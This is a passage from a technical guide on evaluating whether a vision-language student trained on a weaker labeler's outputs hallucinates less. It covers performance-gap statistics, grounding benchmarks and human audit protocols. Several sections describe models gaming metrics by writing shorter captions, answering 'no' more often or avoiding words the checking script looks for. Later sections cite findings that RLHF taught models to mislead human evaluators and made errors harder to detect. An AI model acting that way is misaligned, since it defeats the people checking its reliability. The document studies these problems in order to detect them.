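All the models are tested on the same sample of images because a cluttered photograph tends to be hard for all of them, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the differences between their scores. This can greatly reduce the number of images needed. Suppose the labeler and the ceiling model both hallucinate on 10% of the images, the labeler alone on another 4% and the ceiling model alone on another 2%. Measuring the 2-point gap with a standard error of half a point then takes about 2,400 images. If each model had its own sample, it would take about 9,000 images per model.

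With only 500 shared images, the ceiling model's lead over the labeler has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the ceiling model falls behind in about 3% of draws. When the two nearly tie, the PGR takes large positive or negative values. Fieller's theorem, the standard exact method for the ratio of two normally distributed quantities, gives an interval of infinite length when the denominator can't be distinguished from zero. A sensible rule is to report the PGR only if the 95% interval for the ceiling model's lead lies entirely above zero, and otherwise to report the plain difference between the student and the labeler with its own interval. In this example, the interval for the lead runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the PGR of 0.5 shouldn't be reported.

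If a benchmark asks several questions about each image, the evaluator should resample whole images with all their questions, because answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together. If the benchmark uses cIoU, which isn't an average over images, the evaluator should sum the overlaps and the combined areas again for each resample.

The bootstrap captures only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. A second student trained with a different random seed would get a somewhat different score, and measuring the difference requires training that student.

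Plain differences can support a fairly detailed analysis. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trained its reward models on one dataset, tested them on another and measured how far each student fell short of a model trained on correct labels for the second dataset. Students trained in the ordinary way on weak labels were 6.37 points behind on average. The weakness of the labels accounted for 1.15 points, and the students would have lost the other 5.22 even with correct labels, because they had trained on a different dataset from the one used to test them. An evaluator who trains a vision-language student on photographs and tests it on scanned documents should make the same split, which requires two ceiling models, one trained on correct labels for each kind of image.

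### When the ceiling is lower than the labeler

PGR only makes sense if the ceiling model beats the labeler. The human-label comparison in RLAIF-V, with a 34B labeler and a 7B student, shows what happens when it doesn't. The human labels came from RLHF-V, an earlier project in which people corrected models' responses. The student trained on them hallucinated more than the one trained on the labeler's judgements. The table gives both ratios for each metric that Yu and colleagues report, with the model trained on human labels as the ceiling. Lower is better in the first two rows.

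| Metric | Untuned student | Labeler | Student | "Ceiling" (human labels) | PGR | Training gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | 54.5 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 28.5 | −0.16 | 1.71 |
| Object HalBench, hallucinated objects (%) | 27.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 12.3 | −0.29 | 1.49 |
| AMBER accuracy (%) | 73.5 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 0.26 | 2.28 |
| AMBER F1 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 84.6 | −0.88 | 1.22 |

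The student beats its labeler in every row except AMBER accuracy, yet PGR is negative in exactly those rows where the student wins. The supposed ceiling is below the labeler in every row, which makes the denominator negative and reverses the sign of PGR. Training gain recovered doesn't have this problem, because training on human labels did improve the untuned student. Its values are all above 1, which correctly indicates that the student improved more with the labeler's judgements than with the human labels.

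The human labels weren't bad in themselves. RLHF-V's own 13B model hallucinated in only 12.2% of its Object HalBench responses, although it differed from the 7B student in training method as well as size. If Yu and colleagues are right that corrections of other models' responses suited the 7B student badly, then how good a ceiling a set of correct labels provides depends on the student and can't be inferred from the labels' accuracy.

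Labels from a much stronger model don't guarantee a ceiling either. Yu and colleagues also trained the 7B student on preference data that other researchers had collected from GPT-4V, OpenAI's proprietary vision-language model. Human evaluators agreed with 92.3% of those preferences, but the student hallucinated in 37.9% of its responses. When it was trained on the same amount of data from the 34B open labeler, the rate was 20.6%. With data from the 12B labeler, whose preferences had 90% human agreement, the rate was 33.0%.

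### Choosing a ceiling for open-ended descriptions

In a classification task, each example has one correct label, so the obvious ceiling is the performance of a model trained on those labels. An image has many correct descriptions, so the evaluator has to choose which ones to train the ceiling model on.

When the labeler supplies captions, the ceiling model can train on the same captions after people have corrected them. Existing human captions cost less, but they are usually one sentence long, so a model trained on them will hallucinate less partly because its outputs are shorter.

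Corrected text is a riskier choice for preference pairs. The RLAIF-V student did worse with it, and Yu and colleagues suspect that differences in style were the reason. When the labeler supplies preferences, human annotators should judge the same claims in the same responses as the labeler, so that the two arms differ only in who did the judging.

Some researchers train the ceiling model by a different method from the student. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a text study, trained the student to imitate reasoning written by a smaller model, and its ceiling model was the same student trained by reinforcement learning. Its score, reasoning gap recovered, has the same formula as PGR. It measures how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning a developer can get from a less demanding method. But a low score could come from the labeler's mistakes or from the weaker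 training method, and the formula can't separate the two. The grounding equivalent would compare a student that copies the labeler's boxes with a ceiling model that earns a reward whenever its box matches the true one.

An evaluator without a ceiling model can use a perfect score in its place, as the relative reduction does, which makes the denominator large and stable. With the labeler at 14% and the student at 13%, the student has removed 1/14, or 7%, of the labeler's hallucinations. An error of 1.5 points in either direction in the student's rate would change that figure to −4% or 18%. The ratio is steadier than a PGR but less informative, because it penalizes the student for errors that correct labels couldn't have fixed either.

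If the budget allows two ceiling models, for example one trained on corrected captions and one on human judgements, the better one is the fairer ceiling. The evaluator should choose between them using images outside the test set. Choosing on the test images would favour whichever model happened to score well on them, which would lower the student's PGR.

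## Which benchmarks can show that the student is better grounded?

A PGR is calculated from benchmark scores, and each grounding benchmark measures only part of how faithfully a model describes images. Some count the objects in a model's captions that aren't in the image, others ask the model yes-or-no questions, and others have a language model compare the tested model's responses with a written reference. A student can beat its labeler on one kind of test and lose on another, as the 7B student in RLAIF-V did against its 34B labeler.

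### Counting objects in captions

The standard caption measure is CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). A script picks out the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with a list of objects known to be in the image. The evaluator then reports two rates:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

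The list of true objects combines COCO's annotations with the objects people named in their own captions. With only one of these sources, the script counts some real objects as hallucinated.

CHAIR's script recognises only COCO's 80 object categories and some synonyms. It would find no errors in the labeler's caption from the earlier example, "A grey cat sits on a table beside a blue mug and a plate", because COCO has no category for plates and the script does not check the colour of the mug or the position of the cat.

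Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues used eight prompts for it to make the results more stable. CHAIR results depend heavily on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the same models with "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object was 32.7% with the first prompt and 62.7% with the second.

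The script also makes mistakes, and more of them on some models than on others. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) found that it counts the colour orange as a fruit, "seated" as a seat, and "no dog" as a claim that there is a dog. Such errors made up 127 of the 440 hallucinations it counted for Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 COCO images, but only 9 of 431 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The official count found hallucinations in 57.8% of Qwen's captions and 50.0% of LLaVA's. Removing the miscounts lowered these shares to 46.0% and 49.4%, which reversed the ranking. If a labeler and its student write in different styles, a small gap between their CHAIR scores may come from the script.

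### Asking yes-or-no questions

POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does not use the script. The evaluator asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" about objects that are present and an equal number that are absent, and checks whether the model answers "yes" or "no". The evaluator chooses the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Questions about the last group are usually the hardest. The full benchmark has 27,000 questions about 1,500 images, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

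A model can get a misleadingly high F1, the usual summary score on POPE, by always answering "yes". F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). On a balanced test, this model would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. Li and colleagues found that mPLUG-Owl, a 2023 model, answered "yes" to 96% of the questions about random objects, with an accuracy of 53.3% and an F1 of 68.1. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy and the share of "yes" answers alongside F1.

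POPE tests only whether objects are present. *H-POPE* (2024) extends the format to attributes, and *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers attributes and relations. AMBER's relation questions ask only whether two objects are in direct contact, so they can distinguish a cat on a table from a cat under it, but not a cat to the left of a table from one to the right.

Unlike POPE's, AMBER's questions about whether an object exists are all about absent objects, so the correct answer is always "no". AMBER's F1 also treats "no" as the positive class, so a model that always answers "no" scores well.

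A model that does well on yes-or-no questions can still write inaccurate captions. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared four models on the hardest yes-or-no questions in POPE and on long captions. Shikra, a 7B model, had the highest POPE accuracy, 82.9% against 57.1% for LLaVA-7B. But 24.4% of the objects in Shikra's long captions were hallucinated, compared with 19.7% for LLaVA-7B.

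Enlarging LLaVA's language model from 7B to 33B parameters raised POPE accuracy on the hardest questions from 57.1% to 66.3%, but 82% of long captions contained a hallucination at both sizes. A much larger student may therefore beat its labeler on POPE before learning anything from the labeler, even if its long captions contain hallucinations just as often.

### Judging responses against a reference

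MMHal-Bench tests free-form answers. GPT-4 reads the model's response, a human response and a list of the objects in the image. The benchmark then reports a hallucination rate and an overall score that also rewards informative responses. GPT-4 doesn't see the image, so it can't confirm a true detail that the human response and object list leave out.

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB to give GPT-4 more detailed image descriptions for judging responses. It has 120 images with three instructions each, covering tasks such as reading text, inferring relations and writing stories. GPT-4V drafted several descriptions of each image, GPT-4 merged them, and people corrected the result over at least three rounds. The descriptions average 706 words. GPT-4 uses them to compare the tested model's response with one from GPT-4V on trustworthiness (which response has fewer hallucinations) and overall quality.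 People agree with these verdicts more often than with MMHal-Bench's.

Even a 706-word description leaves out some of what an image shows. The instructions to GPT-4 define a hallucination as anything that conflicts with the description or doesn't appear in it, so a student would be penalised for correctly mentioning something the annotators missed.

### Newer tests

Two newer benchmarks avoid some of these problems. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViCrit-Bench, which has one error planted in each of 607 long, human-checked captions. The model has to quote the wrong words, and a script checks whether they match. There are eight types of error, including counts, colours, positions and text in the image. The images are photographs, documents, images with a lot of text, and abstract images. The best models tested, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 47.7% and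 45.2% of the errors in mid-2025.

ViCrit-Bench tests whether a model can find a planted error. A model can't raise its score by saying less or by always giving the same answer, and no language model acts as the judge. But finding errors is a different skill from avoiding them in one's own captions, and it is close to the work of a labeler that checks claims, so a student could improve at one skill without improving at the other.

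*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations by how easily people notice them. Five people checked each item for up to 20 seconds. An error was obvious if at least four of them judged it correctly, and elusive if at most two did, or if three did but typically took more than 12 seconds. For example, calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error, while calling a boat "wooden" when its material is hard to make out is an elusive one.

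The ITHV dataset has 2,728 items, of which 715 are elusive. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 66.0% of the obvious items right and 37.9% of the elusive ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these scores to 82.6% and 58.9%. A single average would hide the difference between obvious and elusive items. Reference answers are most likely to be wrong on items that people struggle with, so small gaps on the elusive set should be interpreted cautiously.

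### Where the RLAIF-V student wins and loses

In RLAIF-V, where the labeler is the larger model, the verdict depends heavily on the test. The table gives the main automatic results.

| Test | Better | Untuned 7B student | Trained 7B student | 34B labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | Lower | 54.5 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | Lower | 63.5 | 32.3 | 34.4 |
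| RefoMB, trustworthiness wins (%) | Higher | 36.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| MMHal-Bench, overall score | Higher | 1.86 | 2.95 | 3.31 |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions (%) | Higher | 73.5 | 76.8 | 81.4 |
| RefoMB, overall wins (%) | Higher | 16.2 | 22.5 | 35.4 |
| MMStar, accuracy (%) | Higher | 33.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 |

MMStar is a set of 1,500 difficult questions about images, drawn from six other benchmarks. It measures general visual ability.

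The student narrowly beats the labeler in the first three rows. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so the two hallucination rates correspond to 31 and 33 responses. The RefoMB figures come from the 99 instructions that Yu and colleagues set aside for development, where a gap of 2.8 points amounts to about three instructions. If the two models' errors were independent, the 2.1-point gap on Object HalBench would need about 1,850 responses from each model to reach two standard errors.

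The student's lead on RefoMB also comes from one kind of task. On fine-grained perception (recognising objects, characters and their attributes), its trustworthiness win rate was 68.2%, compared with the labeler's 50.0%. The student trailed the labeler on reading text (26.1% to 36.4%) and on reasoning about relations (42.0% to 46.4%). The labeler would be ahead overall without the 24 fine-grained instructions.

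The labeler's leads are mostly larger, including 16.2 points on MMStar and 12.9 on RefoMB's overall wins. AMBER has roughly 14,000 yes-or-no questions, so the 4.6-point gap there is very unlikely to be noise from the choice of questions.

The results suggest that training lowered the student's hallucination rate in free-form responses to about the labeler's level, and possibly slightly below it. However, the student's visual perception remained worse than the labeler's, and its responses were less helpful overall.

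A large student would probably beat a small labeler on MMStar and on overall quality before any training, because those scores depend heavily on general ability. We would therefore learn little about the labels from its wins there.

(Yu and colleagues also report the student's scores when it writes 32 responses and keeps the one that its own preference score ranks highest. That lowers its Object HalBench rate to 6.8%. The fair comparison with a labeler that writes one response is the student's 10.5%.)

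### Lowering the hallucination rate by saying less

A model can have a much lower hallucination rate just because its captions are short. When Zhai and colleagues ran CHAIR on InstructBLIP, a 7B model, only 1.4% of its captions had a hallucinated object, but the captions averaged 2.3 words and 0.8 objects. When the researchers had the same model write captions of about 108 words, 72% contained a hallucination.

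Wang and Lai show what this trade looks like in long captions. Their method checks each object as the model writes it, using the model's own answer to "Is there a cup in this image?" along with signals from inside the model. It refuses the riskiest objects and makes the model continue without them. A setting determines what share of object mentions it refuses. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images, the results were:

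| Mentions refused | Captions with a hallucination (%) | Real objects mentioned (%) | F1 | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 117.9 |
| 20% | 29.2 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 113.2 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 109.3 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 63.0 | 76.8 | 102.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 53.7 | 69.6 | 95.7 |

F1 here combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that the caption mentions. Refusing 20% of mentions improved the captions, raising F1 while removing few real objects. At 50%, the hallucination rate was very low, but the captions omitted nearly half of the real objects.

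Caption length is a poor indicator of how many real objects a model has stopped mentioning. At the 50% setting, captions were only 19% shorter but mentioned a third fewer real objects. For Qwen3-VL-8B at a 35% setting, captions lost 15% of their real objects but were only 3% shorter, because the model filled the space with other text. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports object recall alongside CHAIR for this reason, and AMBER's caption task includes the same measure, called Cover.

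A model can also replace a word the script checks with one the script ignores. Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 check every noun in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of 500 AMBER images. When their method blocked only the objects on AMBER's official list, hallucinations of those objects disappeared, but hallucinations outside the list rose from 153 to 210. If a student was trained on labels from a script or a fixed object list, evaluators should test it with a wider vocabulary.

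The opposite error is to penalise a model for describing more. In AMBER's caption task, GPT-4V mentioned 67.1% of the annotated objects and Qwen-VL 49.4%. GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its responses (30.7% against 23.6%), but a slightly smaller share of the objects it mentioned was wrong (4.6% against 5.5%). The evaluator therefore needs the rate per object as well as the rate per response.

Preference training can push a student toward shorter responses even when the training pairs are matched for length, as they were in RLAIF-V. Yu and colleagues used their trained 12B model to pick the best of 64 responses from LLaVA 1.5 7B. The responses it ranked highest by raw preference score were 7.7 words shorter than average. Dividing the score by response length removed this bias, and the chosen responses were then 3.9 words longer than average.

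### Lowering it by answering "no"

Answering "no" more often on yes-or-no tests is the equivalent of saying less on open-ended ones. The RLAIF-V student appears to have done this on AMBER, and we can estimate how much from its published accuracy and F1.

The precision, recall and accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for their models imply that the correct answer to about 66% of AMBER's questions is "no". If e is the share of questions a model gets wrong, the share of all questions that it correctly answers "no" is

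F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1))

The trained student has an F1 of 0.845 and gets 23.2% of the questions wrong, so the share of questions it correctly answers "no" is 0.845 × 0.232 / (2 × 0.155) = 0.63. The rest of its correct answers must be "yes". The same calculation for the other two models gives the following counts per 100 questions.

| | Untuned student | Trained student | Labeler | Perfect score |
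|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "no" answers | 46 | 63 | 54 | 66 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 27 | 14 | 27 | 34 |
| All "yes" answers, right or wrong | 47 | 17 | 39 | 34 |

The student confirmed about 80% of the true statements that AMBER asked about before training, and about 40% after. For every 100 questions, it correctly denied about 17 more statements and correctly confirmed about 14 fewer, which raised its accuracy by 3.3 points. These figures assume that Yu and colleagues computed F1 as AMBER defines it.

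F1 does not reflect this shift. The student's F1 rose from 77.7 to 84.5, close to the labeler's 85.4. But a model that answered "no" to every AMBER question would have an F1 of about 80, higher than the untuned student's. The method does not always cause this shift. The 12B model that labeled its own training data went from about 38% "yes" answers to 34%, almost exactly the correct share.

### Three meanings of "held out"

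A test is held out if training could not have prepared the student for it. In a grounding experiment, the images, the form of the questions and the judge should all be held out.

CHAIR and much of POPE use COCO photographs, so they may share images with RLAIF-V's training data. RLAIF-V takes its training instructions from COCO, VQA v2, OK-VQA and other datasets, and both VQA v2 and OK-VQA are built on COCO photographs. Using COCO's official validation images does not rule out overlap, because the 2017 release moved most of the 2014 validation images into the training set. An evaluator should compare image identifiers, and look for near-duplicates when the identifiers differ.

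A student trained on COCO learns what COCO scenes usually contain, even if it never sees the test images. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects their models hallucinated were among the ten most common in COCO. A student could score better by learning these frequencies, and the gain might not carry over to other photographs. Testing on images from another collection would show whether it does. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds POPE-style questions from one such collection, Pascal VOC. Each image has questions about one present object and three absent ones, so a model that always answers "no" is 75% accurate.

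AMBER uses images that earlier models had not trained on. The benchmark has been public since 2023, though, so a newer student may have trained on them. Testing on new photographs reduces that risk.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the most direct overlap in question format between training and testing. One of its models trains on about 160,000 questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" about COCO photographs and is then tested on POPE, which asks the same kind of question. A gain could therefore come from practice with the format rather than better grounding. The paper also tests models on POPE after training them only on a localization task. Those results are better evidence because the task shares POPE's images but not its question format.

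The overlap in RLAIF-V is less direct. The labeler's yes-or-no questions resemble those in AMBER and POPE, but the student only sees which of two responses the labeler preferred. The labels can still teach it to avoid the kinds of mistake that yes-or-no questions expose without reducing other kinds. The overlap would be much stronger if a small labeler wrote yes-or-no answers for the student to copy.

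RLAIF-V's captions have a similar problem. Yu and colleagues took their description prompts for training from RLHF-V and also followed RLHF-V in choosing the eight Object HalBench prompts. Evaluators should check that the training and test prompts don't overlap, and should include some test prompts that ask for descriptions in an unfamiliar way.

The labeler should never grade the student. Wang and Lai asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B about objects the models had hallucinated in their own captions. The models rejected between 44% and 62% of these objects, so they would have approved roughly half of their own errors. A labeler would approve the same errors in a student that had copied them.

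The judge should also be unrelated to the models used in training. In RefoMB, GPT-4V drafted the reference descriptions and wrote the competing responses, and GPT-4 is the judge, so the benchmark would be a poor test of a student trained on GPT-4V's preferences. It is a better test of RLAIF-V, whose labeler is an open model, although Zhai and colleagues note that GPT-4 generated the instruction data for LLaVA, the student's model family. If a text model splits responses into claims for the labeler, the evaluator should use a different text model for the test, because the same one would miss the same kinds of claims.

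### A recommended set of tests

No single benchmark measures everything, so an evaluator should run all the models in the experiment on several.

| Test | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long captions of new photographs | Share of mentioned objects that are wrong, share of real objects mentioned, caption length | It tests ordinary description on unseen images and catches a student that says less |
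| AMBER's yes-or-no questions | Accuracy on existence, attributes and relations, split by whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no" | It covers errors that object counts miss and shows whether the student has started to deny everything |
| ViCrit-Bench | Accuracy for each error type and kind of image | It needs no judge, and neither brevity nor a fixed answer helps |
| RefoMB's 261 test instructions, with a judge unrelated to the labeler | Trustworthiness wins and overall wins | It covers free-form tasks and shows whether safer answers have become less useful |
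| ITHV | Accuracy on obvious and elusive errors | It shows whether the student improved only on mistakes that people easily notice |
| MMStar | Accuracy | It shows whether training damaged general visual ability |

POPE and Object HalBench are still useful for comparison with earlier papers, but they cover too little to support the main claim. A claim about localization needs its own test, such as RefCOCO, whose photographs also come from COCO.

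The evaluator should choose one main measure before training anything, because with this many scores a student is likely to beat its labeler on some by chance. The best measure of whether a student describes images more faithfully is the share of wrong objects in its captions of new photographs, provided it mentions at least as many real objects as its labeler does.

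## What can a human audit settle?

In a human audit, people compare a model's responses with the images and mark the errors. They can catch much of what automatic tests miss, such as a wrong colour or position, a misread sign or an object that isn't on a benchmark's list. They can also notice what a caption leaves out.

The labeler described the earlier photograph of the cat under the table as "A grey cat sits on a table beside a blue mug and a plate." CHAIR's script misses all three errors. An auditor can split the caption into seven claims (there is a cat, it is grey, there is a table, the cat is on it, there is a mug, the mug is blue, there is a plate) and reject three. The trained student wrote "A grey cat is on a wooden table with a red mug", which also makes seven claims, one of them wrong. The auditor could add that the labeler didn't mention what the table was made of.

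As with PGR, the result depends on the unit being scored. The labeler gets 43% of its claims wrong and the student 14%, but both captions contain a hallucination, so the two models tie when scored by response.

### The MHumanEval results

The main human comparison of a vision-language student with its labeler uses MHumanEval, a set of 146 prompts that Yu and colleagues took from *RLHF-V* (2023). Fifty prompts come from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, so the set mixes requests for long descriptions with short questions. To limit the cost, annotators recorded only whether each response contained a hallucination. In this comparison, the labeler is larger than the student.

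The last column of the table estimates the hallucination rate the automatic tests would give each model on the same mix of prompts. It averages the model's rates on the two source benchmarks, weighted 50 to 96.

| Model | Responses with a hallucination, by human count | Share | Automatic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 7B student | 98 of 146 | 67.1% | 60% |
| Trained 7B student | 65 of 146 | 44.5% | 25% |
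| 34B labeler | 78 of 146 | 53.4% | 27% |
| Untuned 12B model | 77 of 146 | 52.7% | 31% |
| 12B model trained on its own labels | 52 of 146 | 35.6% | 23% |

The human and automatic hallucination rates are close for the untuned 7B student, but after training the human rate is nearly twice the automatic one. Training cut the automatic rate by 59% and the human rate by 34%, possibly because it mostly removed errors that automatic tests detect well, such as imaginary objects. The comparison is rough, since the 50 Object HalBench prompts may be harder than the rest of that benchmark.

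A response-level count can also miss progress. The responses that people corrected for *RLHF-V* averaged 2.65 wrong segments in about 64 words. A student that fixed two of three errors in every response would keep the same MHumanEval score.

### Why 146 prompts are too few

The student beat its labeler by 13 responses, or 8.9 points. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

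√(0.445 × 0.555 / 146 + 0.534 × 0.466 / 146) ≈ 0.058

or 5.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to 20.3 points, so the labeler could be slightly better than the student. The student's improvement over its untuned version is much clearer, at 22.6 points or four standard errors.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8.9 points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need

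n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.445 × 0.555 + 0.534 × 0.466) / 0.089² ≈ 490

responses from each model.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. McNemar's test makes use of that by looking only at the prompts where the two verdicts differ. If the labeler alone hallucinated on b prompts and the student alone on c, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The numerator is 13 no matter how the errors overlap. If the models' errors were unrelated, their verdicts would differ on about 74 prompts, which gives z = 1.5, the same as before. If the verdicts differed on 43 prompts or fewer, z would exceed 1.96 and the student's lead would be significant. The exact version of the test, which is safer with such small counts, would require 37 or fewer. Yu and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell how many verdicts differed. Publishing the verdict for every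 prompt avoids this problem.

The more often two models fail on the same images, the fewer prompts a paired audit needs:

| Prompts on which the verdicts differ | Prompts needed to detect an 8.9-point gap |
|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated errors) | 490 |
| 40% | 395 |
| 30% | 295 |
| 20% | 195 |

These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if the observed gap were the true one. If the true gap were 5 points and the verdicts differed on 30% of prompts, the evaluator would need about 940 prompts. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest gap that would matter.

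### Checking the automatic judges

People can also check a sample of an automatic judge's verdicts, which takes much less time than judging every response. Yu and colleagues did this for GPT-4's verdicts on RefoMB and MMHal-Bench. They paired up responses from six models and drew 100 pairs from each benchmark. A person agreed with GPT-4's verdict on 96 of the RefoMB pairs and 85 of the MMHal-Bench pairs. The 95% intervals for the agreement rates are roughly 90% to 98% and 77% to 91%.

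The 96% probably overstates how well the judge would separate a student from its labeler. The six models ranged from LLaVA 1.5 7B to GPT-4V, so many of the comparisons must have been easy. The annotator apparently saw the judge's verdicts first, which tends to raise agreement. Even if the figure is right, the judge gets about four verdicts in 100 wrong, and the student's lead over its labeler on RefoMB's trustworthiness score was about three instructions out of 99. Errors that affect both models equally only add noise, but a judge biased toward one model's style could produce a lead of that size.

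The 96% for RefoMB describes the accuracy of the test, while people's 96.7% agreement with the 34B labeler's preference pairs describes the quality of the training labels.

Other projects have hidden the automatic verdict from human raters. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a vision-language benchmark, a human judged 200 responses without seeing the grader's label and agreed with it on 95.5%. For *HALP* (2026), three experts labeled 200 vision-language answers, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports 91.1% agreement on 180 answers from text models.

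The audit for *PVFH-Bench* also covered the benchmark's own annotations. It found that 95.3% of the objects annotated as present were in the image, and 99.1% of those annotated as absent were not. A student that correctly says an object is absent would therefore sometimes lose a point.

Automatic judges do worse when they have to name the kind of error. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had Gemma 3 27B sort responses from five vision-language models into six categories, including invention, miscounting and no error. Its choice matched that of at least one of three human annotators on only 46% to 57% of responses, depending on which model wrote them. People also find naming the error harder than judging correctness. In *HIVE* (2026), an audit of 120 text-model answers, two annotators agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer was correct, but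 only 83% of the time on the type of hallucination.

### Where auditors go wrong

People often miss fine details. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds per item to find the one wrong word in a short description, or to skip the item if everything was correct. Only one participant in five caught the error in the "wooden" boat item. The median response took 2.3 seconds, so most participants probably accepted the claim without checking.

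It is hard to predict which errors people will miss. In their later study, which produced the ITHV dataset, Pang and colleagues found that the errors people caught easily and the errors they missed involved much the same mix of objects, attributes and relations. For one photograph of a boy and a goose, every participant rejected the false claim that it showed a toy gun, but only 40% rejected the claim that the boy's pacifier was a blue candy.

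Auditors also disagree with one another more than you might expect from the high figures for automatic judges. In the study by Mickus and colleagues, three annotators read each response and marked any text that the image didn't support. On randomly chosen model outputs, their agreement on whether a response contained any hallucination was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest rate of the five models, about 65%. On responses that people had written with a deliberate error, the rate was about 78%.

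Planted errors seem easier to agree on than naturally occurring ones. For *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026), two workers sorted planted errors in video descriptions into eight categories and agreed on 96.6% of them. An audit team that practises only on planted errors will overestimate its reliability.

Annotators can also disagree about how many errors a long answer contains. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, a model claims that a black sheep is grazing. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked four short stretches of text, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the whole response. Without a fixed list of claims, they would report four errors, two errors and one error, respectively.

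Specialists need to audit descriptions of specialist images. Most people can't tell whether a description of a chest X-ray is right, and they may accept anything that sounds plausible.

The most serious problem in comparing two models is that people may catch one model's errors more often than the other's. Pang and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They collected 100 sentences containing a hallucination from each version and showed them to ten people who didn't know which version had written them. The participants detected 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's. When the training also penalised errors that people tend to miss, detection rose to 77.2%.

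A difference like this can make the trained model look better than the original when it is not. If both versions hallucinated in 40% of their sentences, auditors with those detection rates would report 28% for the original model and 24% for the trained one. The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain, because the test used only 100 sentences per model and the models were prompted to guess boldly at unclear details.

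*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect in text. Training on human feedback led evaluators to approve more answers, even though the answers were not correct more often. A vision-language student trained on a labeler's preferences might change in the same way, because the training discourages only the errors the labeler notices.

### An audit protocol

The following steps are meant to limit these problems.

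1. Collect photographs that none of the models could have trained on. Fix the number in advance from the smallest gap that matters, and collect enough of each kind of image to report it separately.
2. Have the labeler, the untuned student, the trained student and the ceiling model each write one response to every image, with the same prompt and settings.
3. Before anyone reads the responses, have someone list what a good description of each image should mention. The share of the list that a response covers measures omissions. This has to be a separate step, because guidelines like those of Mickus and colleagues ask only whether the text is true.
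4. Split each response into atomic claims with a text model that played no part in the training, and have a person correct the list. Every annotator then judges the same claims.
5. Remove model names and any formatting that gives the model away, and shuffle the responses. Give the responses to one image to different annotators, since people get better at judging an image they have already studied. Each annotator should see equal numbers from every model, so that a strict annotator affects them all equally.
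6. Have two annotators independently mark each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to tell, and record the type of error. They should be able to zoom in, and there should be no time limit.
7. Mix in some correct responses, and some with a single planted error. These show whether an annotator is rejecting everything or accepting everything.
8. Have a third person, who also doesn't know the source, decide the claims on which the two annotators disagree.

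The annotators need written rules for borderline claims. Mickus and colleagues count "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in view. Hedged claims are harder, and published rules for them differ. *Tone Matters* (2026) does not count a response as a hallucination if it expresses appropriate uncertainty about something missing or illegible, whereas Mickus and colleagues told annotators to ignore the hedge and judge the underlying claim. If the student has learned to write "possibly" more often than its labeler, the choice of rule could decide which model scores better. The simplest solution is to mark hedged claims separately and report the results under both rules.

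### Agreement and missed errors

Evaluators usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

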